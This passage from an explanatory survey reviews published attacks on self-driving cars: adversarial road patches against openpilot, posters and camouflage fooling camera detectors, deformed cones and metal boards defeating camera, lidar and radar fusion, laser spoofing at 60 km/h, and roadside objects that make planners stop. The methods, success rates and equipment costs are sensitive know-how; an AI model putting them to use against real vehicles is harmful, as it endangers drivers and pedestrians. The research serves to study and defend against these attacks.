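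Fooling a single frame achieves almost nothing. The software limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph one bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to keep working as the car drifts, and the drift changes what the camera sees next. Sato and colleagues therefore calculated the views that their own attack would cause:

1. Take a recording of an ordinary drive along the road, convert each frame to a view from above, and add the patch.
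2. Run openpilot on the first frame and note its steering command.
3. Use a simple model of the car's motion to work out where that command would take it, and shift and rotate the next frame to match.
4. Continue to the end of the recording, adjust the patch so that the planned path bends more, and start again.

The team counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. With a patch 12 metres long, their method succeeded in 66% of cases. Expectation over transformation, applied to single frames, succeeded in none, because it samples possible views at random and ignores how the attack itself moves the car. Extra white lines, modelled on an earlier test with a Tesla, succeeded in 2.5%. With patches 36 metres long, the team's method succeeded in 100% of cases, expectation over transformation in 50% and the extra white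 lines in 54%.

They ran four kinds of test:

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital images | Patch added to 40 clips of real drives, once to steer left and once to steer right | 97.5% to 100% success, in about 0.9 seconds on average |
| 1:12 scale model | Printed road and patch, filmed by a stationary openpilot camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
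| Simulator | openpilot driving a virtual car from 18 starting positions | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time |
| Full-size Toyota Camry | False lane data fed into openpilot at 28 mph, with no patch on the road | The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

In the scale-model test, a printed patch produced the steering error under 12 levels of light. The Camry test showed that such an error can cause a collision despite the Camry's safety features. The car's automatic emergency braking never intervened, and its collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. But no test combined a printed patch with a moving car. The two tests also involved different attacks, because the scale model represented a patch 12 metres long, while the Camry's false data came from the simulator, which used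 a 70-metre patch.

Sato and colleagues also assumed full knowledge of the software. When they tried patches on other versions of openpilot's lane model, the average transfer rate was 63%. Openpilot 0.11 uses the detected lane lines only for display, so an attacker would now have to design the patch to alter the model's predicted path directly.

### Inventing vehicles on the road

Many newer detectors combine images from several cameras into one internal, top-down map of the surroundings and look for objects on it. A false object on this map has a three-dimensional position, which a planner can act on.

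For AdvRoad, their road-poster attack, Wang and colleagues trained a network to generate posters that would make a camera-based detector report a vehicle and would look like the road surfaces in more than 2,000 real photographs. They then searched the network's possible outputs for the poster that worked best in a given scene. On one detector, this search raised the success rate from 23.4% to 62.6%.

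Those figures come from posters added digitally to nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Across six detectors, 37% to 63% of attempts produced a false vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The team also tested a flat photograph of a real car with no adversarial design, which succeeded in 6% to 45% of attempts. On one detector, AdvRoad beat the photograph by only 4 percentage points. Part of the weakness is therefore that detectors can mistake an ordinary picture of a car for a real one. AdvRoad's advantage is that a human driver is less likely to notice it, and the team gave up some effectiveness for this. An earlier, brightly coloured poster fooled one detector 91% of the time, compared with 62.6% for AdvRoad.

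In the team's printed-poster tests, the success rate fell from about half in sunlight to 28.3% in shade. These rates are shares of detection attempts and don't measure whether a car would brake. The digital tests placed posters 7 to 10 metres away, and a car at 30 mph covers that 3-metre range in under a quarter of a second.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, deliberately target a narrow range of views by stretching a flat picture of a car so that it looks solid from one camera height and distance, as in three-dimensional street art. In the driving simulator CARLA, the illusion fooled four detectors that had not been used to design it, but only from about 6 to 9 metres away. Shuvo and Hossain did not test it on a real road. They estimate that at 30 to 40 mph a car would have about half a second to react, which is too little for a safe manoeuvre but enough for a sudden stop.

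### Hiding a vehicle from several cameras

A small patch on one side of a car isn't visible to a camera viewing the car from another side. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues covered the whole car instead. They created pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that only one contained the car. They then searched for a paint pattern that made the detector's internal bird's-eye-view (BEV) map with the car as similar as possible to the map without it.

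The comparison works only if it focuses on the part of the map around the car. The car affects about 3% of the area, so when the team compared entire maps, irrelevant differences outweighed the relevant ones. On the detector BEVFormer, average precision for the car was 0.618 with normal paint and 0.612 with camouflage designed by comparing entire maps. It fell to 0.191 when the comparison covered only the area around the car. An attack aimed directly at the detection scores lowered it only to 0.564.

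These results came from CARLA. A test of individual viewpoints, also run in CARLA, found that the camouflage failed from some of them. From one direction at 15 metres, precision was 0.641, no worse than the overall figure for normal paint. From the same direction at 40 metres, it was almost zero.

Lyu and colleagues also printed the pattern, wrapped a full-size Audi in it and photographed it with a six-camera rig. BEVFormer missed the car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the same car with normal paint. The camouflage transferred to three other detectors, with success rates of 42% to 64%. An older camouflage, designed for single-camera detectors, achieved 29% to 43% on those three, so some of the effect may come from the car's strange appearance rather than the new method. The team used separate sets of 150 samples from different distances and directions, but did not measure how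 long the car stays hidden from an approaching vehicle, which is what matters if a tracker needs only a few detections.

### Misjudging distance

A car can also detect an object correctly but misjudge how far away it is. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. For aligned cameras, the distance is

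$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

where *Z* is the distance to the object, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras, and *d* is the shift in pixels. Nearby objects shift more.

Repeating patterns make stereo matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, so an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches each stripe to its neighbour, it will measure a shift of 20 or 10 pixels and place the object at 15 or 30 metres.

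*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Florida, describes an attack that Sara Rampazzi's team developed with two Japanese universities. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a target vehicle. This made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of the target to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a full-size vehicle at a controlled test site, and found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

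The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a surrogate, because the images themselves are ambiguous. This makes the third premise much easier to meet than for a patch designed against one detector. However, the attack applies only to systems that rely on stereo cameras, and the university's announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could cause the error. A striped fence may also produce the same false distance without an attacker.

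## Attacks on lidar and on fused sensors

A patch or a coat of paint changes how an object looks, but not its shape or position. The camouflaged Audi in the previous section would still have reflected laser pulses, so a car with lidar might have detected it even though the camera software did not. An attacker can also corrupt lidar's measurements with a laser, but this does not necessarily fool the camera.

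This is the security argument for sensor fusion: an attacker is unlikely to fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, spell out the assumption behind it. If at least one sensor escapes the attack, some fusion method could rely on that sensor and correct the error. The arithmetic also favours the defender, provided that the sensors fail independently:

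$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{camera misses})\times P(\text{lidar misses})$$

If a patch hides an obstacle from the camera in 90% of frames, and the lidar misses it in 5% of frames for unrelated reasons, both sensors miss it in only 4.5% of frames.

However, an attacker may find something that makes both sensors fail together, and then the multiplication no longer applies. A suitable fusion method also can help only if the car uses it.

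The difficulty of an attack depends largely on how the software combines the sensors' results. If it reports an obstacle whenever either sensor finds one, a hiding attack has to fool both sensors, but an appearing attack needs to fool only one. If it requires both sensors to agree, the reverse is true. With a majority vote among three sensors, either attack has to fool two.

### One shape for two sensors

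Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would defeat camera and lidar together. An object's shape affects both sensors. Moving part of its surface changes where the laser pulses land and how far they travel, as well as the outline and shading in the camera image. Stickers alone would not have worked, because they change an object's colour and barely affect lidar. Combining stickers with a laser would have meant synchronising two attacks.

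The team concentrated on a traffic cone, which drivers expect to see on a road and which is often battered. They searched for a slightly deformed cone that both models would miss:

$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[c_{\text{lidar}}\big(t(S')\big)+c_{\text{cam}}\big(t(S')\big)+\lambda R(S',S)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert S'-S\rVert_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

Here *S* is the normal cone, *S′* is an altered version and *S*\* is the best one found. Each *t* is a position and rotation drawn from the range *T*, and 𝔼 is the average over them, as in expectation over transformation. The terms *c*<sub>lidar</sub> and *c*<sub>cam</sub> are the two models' confidence that an object is there. *R*, with weight *λ*, penalises rough surfaces that would be hard to print, and *ε* limits how far any point on the surface can move along each axis. The search looks for a cone close to the normal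 shape that gives the lowest combined confidence from many viewpoints. If neither model detects the cone, no rule for combining their results can recover the detection.

To run this search, the team needed to know how each small change of shape would alter both sensors' data. They simulated the laser points and the camera image from the same three-dimensional model, so that the two always described the same object. One step in the lidar software divides space into cells and summarizes each cell, for example by counting the points in it. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the counts unchanged, but they jump when it crosses into another cell, so they gave no indication of which way to adjust the shape. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve, which gave the search a direction at every step.

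The attack depended on careful design. The optimised cone fooled both models in all 100 test scenes, with no point moved more than 2 centimetres along any axis. Random dents of about the same average size worked in 8% of scenes, and dents designed by a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, worked in 9%. Ordinary wear on a cone is therefore unlikely to have the same effect. In a survey of 105 people, respondents generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

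### How far the cone results reach

For the main tests, the team built four fusion systems by pairing two lidar models from different versions of Apollo with two camera models, Apollo's own and YOLO v3. Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, both combine lidar and camera results using hand-written rules. The team digitally added altered cones, benches and ride-on toy cars to recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, and counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object. The success rate was 100% for cones and benches and 91% to 97% for toy cars. When the team varied the cone's distance between 5 and 35 metres against one of the systems, the average success rate stayed above 95%.

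Toy cars designed against one system succeeded against the others about 75% of the time. This probably overstates how well the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar car. Each system combined one of two lidar models with one of two camera models, so there are twelve ways to design a toy car against one system and test it on another. In eight of the twelve, the two systems share a model, so the toy car was already designed against half of the target.

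To see whether the car would actually crash, the team put Apollo in control of a virtual car at 30 km/h (19 mph) and placed the cone in its lane. They also tested printed objects with real sensors, but in separate experiments:

| Test | Object | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Apollo driving | Full-size virtual cone | Simulated camera and lidar | 100 collisions in 100 runs; none in 100 runs with a normal cone |
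| Miniature road | Printed cone, about one-seventh scale | Real phone camera and real lidar, both stationary | Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions; they found the normal cone at 19 |
| Full-size road, human driver | Printed 75-centimetre cube | Real lidar on a vehicle, no camera test | Detected in 1 of 108 frames; a normal box in 84 of 99 |

In the simulator, neither model detected the cone in any frame, so the tracker had no earlier detection to carry forward, unlike in the early stop-sign tests. Hitting a plastic cone would do little damage, but the same method worked on other shapes, and an attacker could make the object heavier.

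The tests with real sensors support a weaker conclusion than the simulation does. The miniature cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. A car at 30 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs nearly 12 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the cone from much farther away. The full-size object was a cube rather than a cone, and the team tested it on the older Apollo lidar model. They later lost access to the vehicle, so nobody in the study drove a real car with both sensors towards a full-size cone. The attacker in these experiments also had full knowledge of both models.

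### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, and works in bad weather and darkness. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an object built to defeat all three sensors.

Their attack on radar places a tilted, smooth metal surface in front of a car, which reflects part of the radio signal away from the receiver, much as a mirror reflects light. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold so that it doesn't react to every tree and lamp post. The surface therefore doesn't need to cover the whole car; it only has to weaken the car's echo below that threshold. The team put metal foil and a coloured pattern on a piece of cardboard. The pattern misleads the camera model, while the board blocks some laser pulses and reflects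 others, which changes the lidar's point cloud.

The team tested the boards with a real car carrying lidar, a camera and radar. Two drones held two small boards near another vehicle while the car drove towards it, from 30 metres away to 5. Without the boards, each sensor's software detected the vehicle in at least 97% of frames. With them, detection fell to 4% for lidar, 7% for the camera and zero for radar. Even when a detection by any one sensor counted, the strictest test for a hiding attack, the vehicle was detected in only 10% of frames. That rate was zero beyond 15 metres, 5% between 15 and 10 metres, and 24% closer than that.

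Drones hovering around a car would attract attention, so the team also tried mounting boards on the vehicle itself, disguised as an advertisement and part of a roof sign. The detection rate was 6% for lidar, 1% for the camera and zero for radar. An attacker could mount these boards on their own car and park it in the road.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues fed the recorded perception results into Apollo's planner, so the collisions happened only in software. The planner stopped 8 metres short of the vehicle without the attack and drove into it in both attacked scenes. The occasional detections at close range came too late, and a tracker might have dismissed them as false alarms. This is stronger evidence than a detector's error rate alone, but the real car was not responding to the planner's decisions.

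The attacker needs a lot of knowledge and preparation. The team assumed full access to the fusion system and let the attacker choose the road, the weather and the vehicle to hide. In tests on recorded scenes with simulated radar, boards in calculated positions succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 1% for boards in random positions.

The same team also measured how much each fusion system depends on each sensor. They attacked one sensor at a time, recorded how far the system's final confidence moved, and scaled the results so that the shares add up to 1:

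| Fusion system | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
| Radarnet | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RRPN | not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| WBFusion | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

WBFusion combines finished lists of detections from separate models, and it depends almost equally on each sensor. The other systems merge the sensor data earlier, and most of them depend heavily on one sensor. RRPN uses the radar to decide where to look in the camera image, so if the radar misses a car, the system may never search the part of the image that shows it. The number of sensors on a car is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker has to fool.

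### False laser returns

Against a system that depends mostly on lidar, an attacker may not need an object that fools every sensor. The alternative is to interfere with the timing of the laser pulses, from which the lidar calculates distance:

$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. The echo from an object 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If a stronger pulse from an attacker arrives 33 nanoseconds earlier, the lidar places the object at 15 metres. Many lidars cannot reliably tell the two pulses apart.

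An injection attack uses false returns to create points where there is no object. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 2015, when researchers received a lidar's pulses and sent them back. Relaying delays the pulse, so the false object could never appear closer than the attacker's device. To place a false object closer than that, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire and time a pulse accordingly.

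A removal attack displaces the points that belong to a real object. With precise timing, the attacker can make them appear so close to the sensor that the lidar discards them as unreliable. The attacker can also flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the points at random distances so that they no longer resemble the object. Flooding does not require the attacker to predict the lidar's timing, because at least one false pulse will arrive during every measurement.

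As with cameras, an attack must last longer to hide a real object than to create a fake one. To hide an object, the attack must also erase almost all of the object's lidar points.

According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, a vehicle just ahead of the car produces about 2,000 lidar points, but early injection attacks could add only 10 to 200. Those attacks succeeded because some detectors accepted a sparse cluster as a vehicle. With better equipment, the team injected more than 6,000 points into one older lidar, enough to reproduce the shape of a whole vehicle. A more robust model might not help against this attack, because the detector is correctly recognising the shape in false data.

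Software can use a camera image to detect a false lidar object, but only if it checks for the kind of mismatch that the object creates. A single image gives a car's direction much more reliably than its distance. An attacker could therefore place false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but closer, and they would still line up with the car in the image.

False points can also mislead a car about its own position, because many systems estimate their movement by matching successive lidar scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) changed the false points over time so that the matching went wrong even in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks had often failed because landmarks were plentiful. Their proposed defence, a form of fusion, compares the result with the car's inertial sensors, which the attacker's laser cannot affect because they measure motion without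 using outside light.

### Random timing and fingerprints

Newer lidars have two features that resist false returns, although manufacturers introduced both to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. One is timing randomisation, which varies the moment at which each pulse leaves the sensor. The attacker cannot predict that moment, so false points appear at unpredictable distances. Each nanosecond of uncertainty moves a point by about 15 centimetres, so weak randomisation may leave the attacker some control over the shape the points form.

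With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends a recognisable signal and accepts only echoes that match it. In the lidars researchers have measured, the signal appears to be a pair of pulses with a changing gap. A single false pulse has no second pulse at the right gap, so the lidar rejects it.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested injection on seven lidars. On the two older models, they timed their pulses to the scan. This was impossible on the others, so they fired rapidly and counted how many false points got through:

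| Lidar | Protection | False points | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | No; it fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
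| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The Livox Horizon registered the most false points, but they formed noise rather than a vehicle. The attacker could produce a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, the lidar used in almost all earlier injection research. The results of that research therefore can't be assumed to hold for newer sensors without new tests.

Random timing does much less against removal by flooding, which never depended on prediction. Fingerprinting held up better at first, and on the XT32 only about 2% of the false pulses got through. Some did so by chance, because two of the attacker's pulses happened to have the right gap. If the lidar tolerates a timing error of *T*<sub>tol</sub> and the attacker's pulses arrive *T*<sub>gap</sub> apart, the chance of a match is roughly

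$$P(\text{match})\approx\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{T_{\text{tol}}}{T_{\text{gap}}}\right)$$

A faster stream of pulses raises this chance, but it also heats the laser and weakens each pulse until the lidar registers the real echo instead. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan, reduced the heating by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The attacker needs gray-box knowledge of roughly where the lidar is pointing, but not the exact timing of each pulse. In stationary tests, the method removed at least 96% of the points in a limited area on two fingerprinting lidars. It also hid a real car from Apollo's lidar detector in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

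A lidar maker could use a more complicated fingerprint, but the extra pulses would add laser energy, and eye safety limits how much a sensor can emit. A flooded point cloud is close to random noise, so *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026) tries to recover the scene from the full light signal that the sensor receives. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. It is meant to resist an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict those choices, which is a more demanding standard than preventing accidental interference.

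Even a perfect fingerprint would not stop every false return. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) presents an attack that uses mirrors to add objects to a lidar's point cloud or remove them. A mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, fingerprint included, so a fingerprint check would not reject them. The attack needs no laser and no knowledge of the scan. It can also produce a plausible lidar object that is missing from the camera image. Fusion software could treat this mismatch as a sign of an attack, but it would still need a rule for how the car should respond to an obstacle that only one sensor detects.

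### The test at 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had tested laser attacks on moving targets only at up to 5 km/h and from no more than 15 metres away. At that speed a car can stop almost at once. To find out whether the attack would still work at normal road speeds, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed a device beside a private test road. The device could find a lidar from the infrared light it emits and keep a laser aimed at it. They began the attack when the car was up to 110 metres away.

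A human drove the car in all of the high-speed runs. In separate, much slower runs, Autoware.ai controlled a small development vehicle:

| Attack | Lidar | Driver and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a pedestrian | Livox Horizon, random timing | Human, 60 km/h | Hidden in 100% of cases from 70 to 30 metres, 96% from 30 to 20 metres |
| Removal of a pedestrian | Hesai AT128, fingerprinting | Human, 60 km/h | 100% from 70 to 40 metres, 87% from 40 to 30, 50% from 30 to 20 |
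| Injection of a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c, no protection | Human, 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres |
| Removal of an inflatable car | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware.ai, 5 km/h | The vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Injection of a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware.ai, 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped, and stayed stopped during the attack |

The Livox Horizon result is the strongest of these. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 20 metres, so the laser clearly caused the failure. The attack worked about as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h, so the device could follow a moving car accurately enough.

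The team chose 20 metres because a car travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph) needs that distance to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian became visible at 20 metres and the software took another 5 metres to confirm the detection, a car braking at that rate would still be moving at about 30 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. In the test, the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety, so a properly working car would not have needed to stop. The 96% is a component-level success rate, measured on the detector.

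The figures for the fingerprinting lidar are harder to interpret because Apollo's detector often missed the pedestrian at close range even without an attack. It found the pedestrian reliably beyond 50 metres, but only 49% of the time between 30 and 20 metres, so an attack success rate of 50% at that distance shows little or no effect. The attack had a clear effect between 50 and 40 metres, where it hid the pedestrian every time, compared with a normal detection rate of 70%. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate at close range mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light, which it used for timing.

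The Autoware.ai tests show system-level effects on a real vehicle, which most work in this field does not. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before the inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it under attack. However, both tests used an older lidar without random timing or fingerprinting, and the team does not report a success rate over many runs. They drove at 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the site's limit was 15 km/h.

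In these tests, Autoware.ai found objects with a conventional algorithm that groups nearby lidar points, not with a neural network, so the attack succeeded without fooling a learned model. The collision therefore doesn't depend on the argument's first premise, that some input fools the model, but it still depends on the other four.

No single run combined all the parts of the threat. No software was driving in the 60 km/h runs, and the software was tested only at low speed, on a vehicle with an unprotected lidar. The researchers see no major technical obstacle to combining these parts on a public road. They put the device's cost at about $2,300, plus around $10,000 for laboratory instruments, and say it took considerable engineering effort to build.

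### Straight roads, known heights and other sensors

The roadside attack assumes a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. The team set their device at that height beforehand, so it only had to turn from side to side. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree puts the laser 1.7 metres off target. On a hill or in a dip, the sensor could move above or below the beam.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable, because cars mostly reach high speeds on flat, straight roads. They also expect that vertical tracking would not be difficult to add. The height assumption is easy to meet for a fleet of identical robotaxis, since the attacker can measure one and wait for another, but it would be harder for a mix of privately owned cars. Other traffic is a more serious obstacle. The car covers the stretch from 70 to 20 metres in three seconds, and a lorry that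 blocks the laser for part of that time could give the lidar a clear view of the pedestrian.

An attacker in another vehicle could avoid some of these problems by staying close to the target. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark for testing lidar software against simulated attacks. Some of its false objects stay fixed at one place on the road, while others keep a constant position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Its removal attacks copy the capabilities of the 2025 attack. Simulation lets researchers test many more situations than they could stage on a private road, but the results depend on how well the simulated laser matches a real one.

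The study also leaves the fusion argument largely untested, because its laser targeted only one lidar, whereas robotaxis such as Waymo's combine lidar with cameras and radar. Several lidars may help less than expected, because manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping their scans, so only one sensor may cover a given area. A camera that recognises the pedestrian is a better safeguard, if the software gives its detection enough weight. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces how sensor errors lead to accidents, lists lidar removal as a cause of collisions only where lidar dominates the fusion.

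Flooding is also conspicuous because it fills part of the point cloud with random noise. Software should be able to recognise this and slow the car down. That would make a collision less likely, but an attacker who only wanted to hold up traffic would still succeed.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues told five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving about the attack before publishing, according to their conference slides. One carmaker asked them to delay publication while it investigated the effect on its vehicles.

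## Exploiting a planner that sees correctly

The attacks on cameras and lidar all make the car perceive the road incorrectly. An attacker can instead leave the car's perception accurate and create a real situation that the planner handles badly. Extra sensors don't help against this, because there is no false reading for them to correct.

The weakness is usually caution. Suppose that if the car carries on, the chance of a collision is *p*. If a collision costs *H* and a needless stop costs *D*, the car should stop whenever

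$$pH>(1-p)D,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{D}{D+H}$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the risk of a collision is above about 0.01%. Many planners use fixed distances and time limits instead of this calculation, but their developers choose those limits with the same imbalance in mind. An attacker can therefore make the car stop by bringing something harmless just inside a limit, even if a collision remains unlikely.

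### Semantic denial of service

An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer until it stops responding. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) use the term "semantic denial of service" for an attack that leaves the software running normally but causes it to make an overly cautious driving decision instead of a normal one. As a result, the car fails at its task or does it much worse. It may brake hard, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

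The team expected this weakness to be common in commercial cars, because a single fatal crash can ruin a company. They cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect a planning fault, but the cause hasn't been officially explained. Waymo cars have also had trouble pulling away from stop signs, because human drivers took advantage of their hesitation.

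Wan and colleagues allow the attacker to add only objects that a competent driver would ignore, such as a box on the verge, a parked bicycle or a car keeping to its own lane. If someone leaves a sofa in front of the car, the car is right to stop, so they don't count that as a vulnerability.

### How PlanFuzz searches

Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program many varied inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Fuzzers usually look for software crashes, which are easy to recognise. A needless stop is harder to recognise because stopping is often correct.

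The team solved this with planning invariants, rules about what the planner should keep doing. An invariant specifies a driving scenario, limits on the objects around the car, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain while the objects stay within those limits. For following a lane, the rule is roughly:

$$\big(\forall x\in O:\ \text{harmless}(x)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,\text{Stop}$$

Here *O* is the set of objects around the car. A static object is harmless if it is completely off the road. To count as harmless, a pedestrian must be off the road and not heading towards the car's path, and a vehicle must be following the car or show no sign of entering its path. The team based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. If every object is harmless and the planner still stops, PlanFuzz has found a vulnerability.

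The search works like this:

1. Take a recorded drive in which the planner behaves normally, and add random objects.
2. Move any object that breaks the limits to the nearest place where it doesn't, and give moving objects lawful paths.
3. Run the planner and measure how close it came to the unwanted decision.
4. Keep the most promising sets of objects, vary and recombine them, and repeat.

The third step needs more than the planner's output, because if the output is "keep driving" wherever the box stands, it doesn't show which way to move the box. PlanFuzz therefore measures how far the program's route through the code was from one that ends in a stop, and how close the numbers in the relevant comparisons were to changing the result. If the planner stops when a gap is under 2.11 metres, a gap of 2.2 metres is more promising than one of 3 metres.

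With both the limits and the distance measure, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw. It took 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 without the step that enforces the limits. A standard fuzzer found nothing in 24 hours. All these runs started from recordings in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so they don't show how long a new search would take.

PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code because its intended users are developers. But once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs only the right objects to exploit it.

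### The nine vulnerabilities

Wan and colleagues tested three planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14, using 40 simulated drives. They gave the planners the true size and position of every object, so perception errors could not have caused the results. They found nine vulnerabilities:

| Situation | Software | Object that should not matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
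| Following a lane | Autoware.AI | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware.AI | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
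| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

All seven Apollo flaws were present in both versions, and the team confirmed that those in 5.0 remained in 6.0, the latest release at the time. Eight of the nine flaws overall came from overly cautious distances or rules for judging what others intend to do. The ninth, in which an object off the road stops the car from using the oncoming lane, was probably a programming bug.

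The bicycle case takes place at a four-way stop much like the junction in the first section. At these stops, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for each to leave. It wrongly included bicycles parked near the road, so in the simulation the car waited indefinitely at an empty junction.

### Boxes beside an empty lane

The lane-following flaw in Apollo comes down to simple arithmetic. Before driving on, the planner checks whether the car fits between the objects on either side, and it adds a safety buffer *b* to each object. With a box just outside each edge of the lane, the usable width is

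$$w_{\text{usable}}=w_{\text{lane}}-2b$$

Apollo's buffer was 0.4 metres on each side. In a 2.7-metre lane, which the team gives as the minimum width for urban areas, that leaves 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the lane as blocked, even though it is empty and a human driver in the middle would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and stays there.

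This flaw affects only lanes narrower than about 2.9 metres. Autoware.AI had a buffer of 1.2 metres, and the team calculated that boxes could stop it in single lanes up to 4.35 metres wide, which covers most ordinary roads.

In a simulator, the team had Autoware.AI drive a car towards two boxes beside a clear lane. The car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The team ran this test more than ten times, along with one in which Apollo waited for parked bicycles and another in which it gave up a lane change because of a following car. In *Demo*, Wan, Shen and colleagues ran a related simulation on a motorway exit, where another vehicle hit the stopped car from behind.

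In a more limited test with a real vehicle, a person drove a lidar-equipped Lincoln along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin. The team then ran Autoware's detection, tracking and planning software on the recorded sensor data. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This was the same decision as in the simulator, but the software never controlled the car.

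The boxes are real objects, so the tracker and any extra sensors make the attack more reliable. A patch, by contrast, has to deceive the system for long enough to work. It is unclear whether commercial cars have similar limits. All three planners used hand-written rules. A planner trained on human driving might squeeze past the boxes as people do, but it might also have cautious habits of its own that developers couldn't find by reading the code.

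### Misleading the forecast

An attacker can also exploit the planner's reliance on forecasts by driving near the target car along a slightly unusual path. The target tracks this path accurately, but its prediction model makes a wrong forecast from it. Unlike the boxes, this attack fools a model, so it depends on the argument's first premise.

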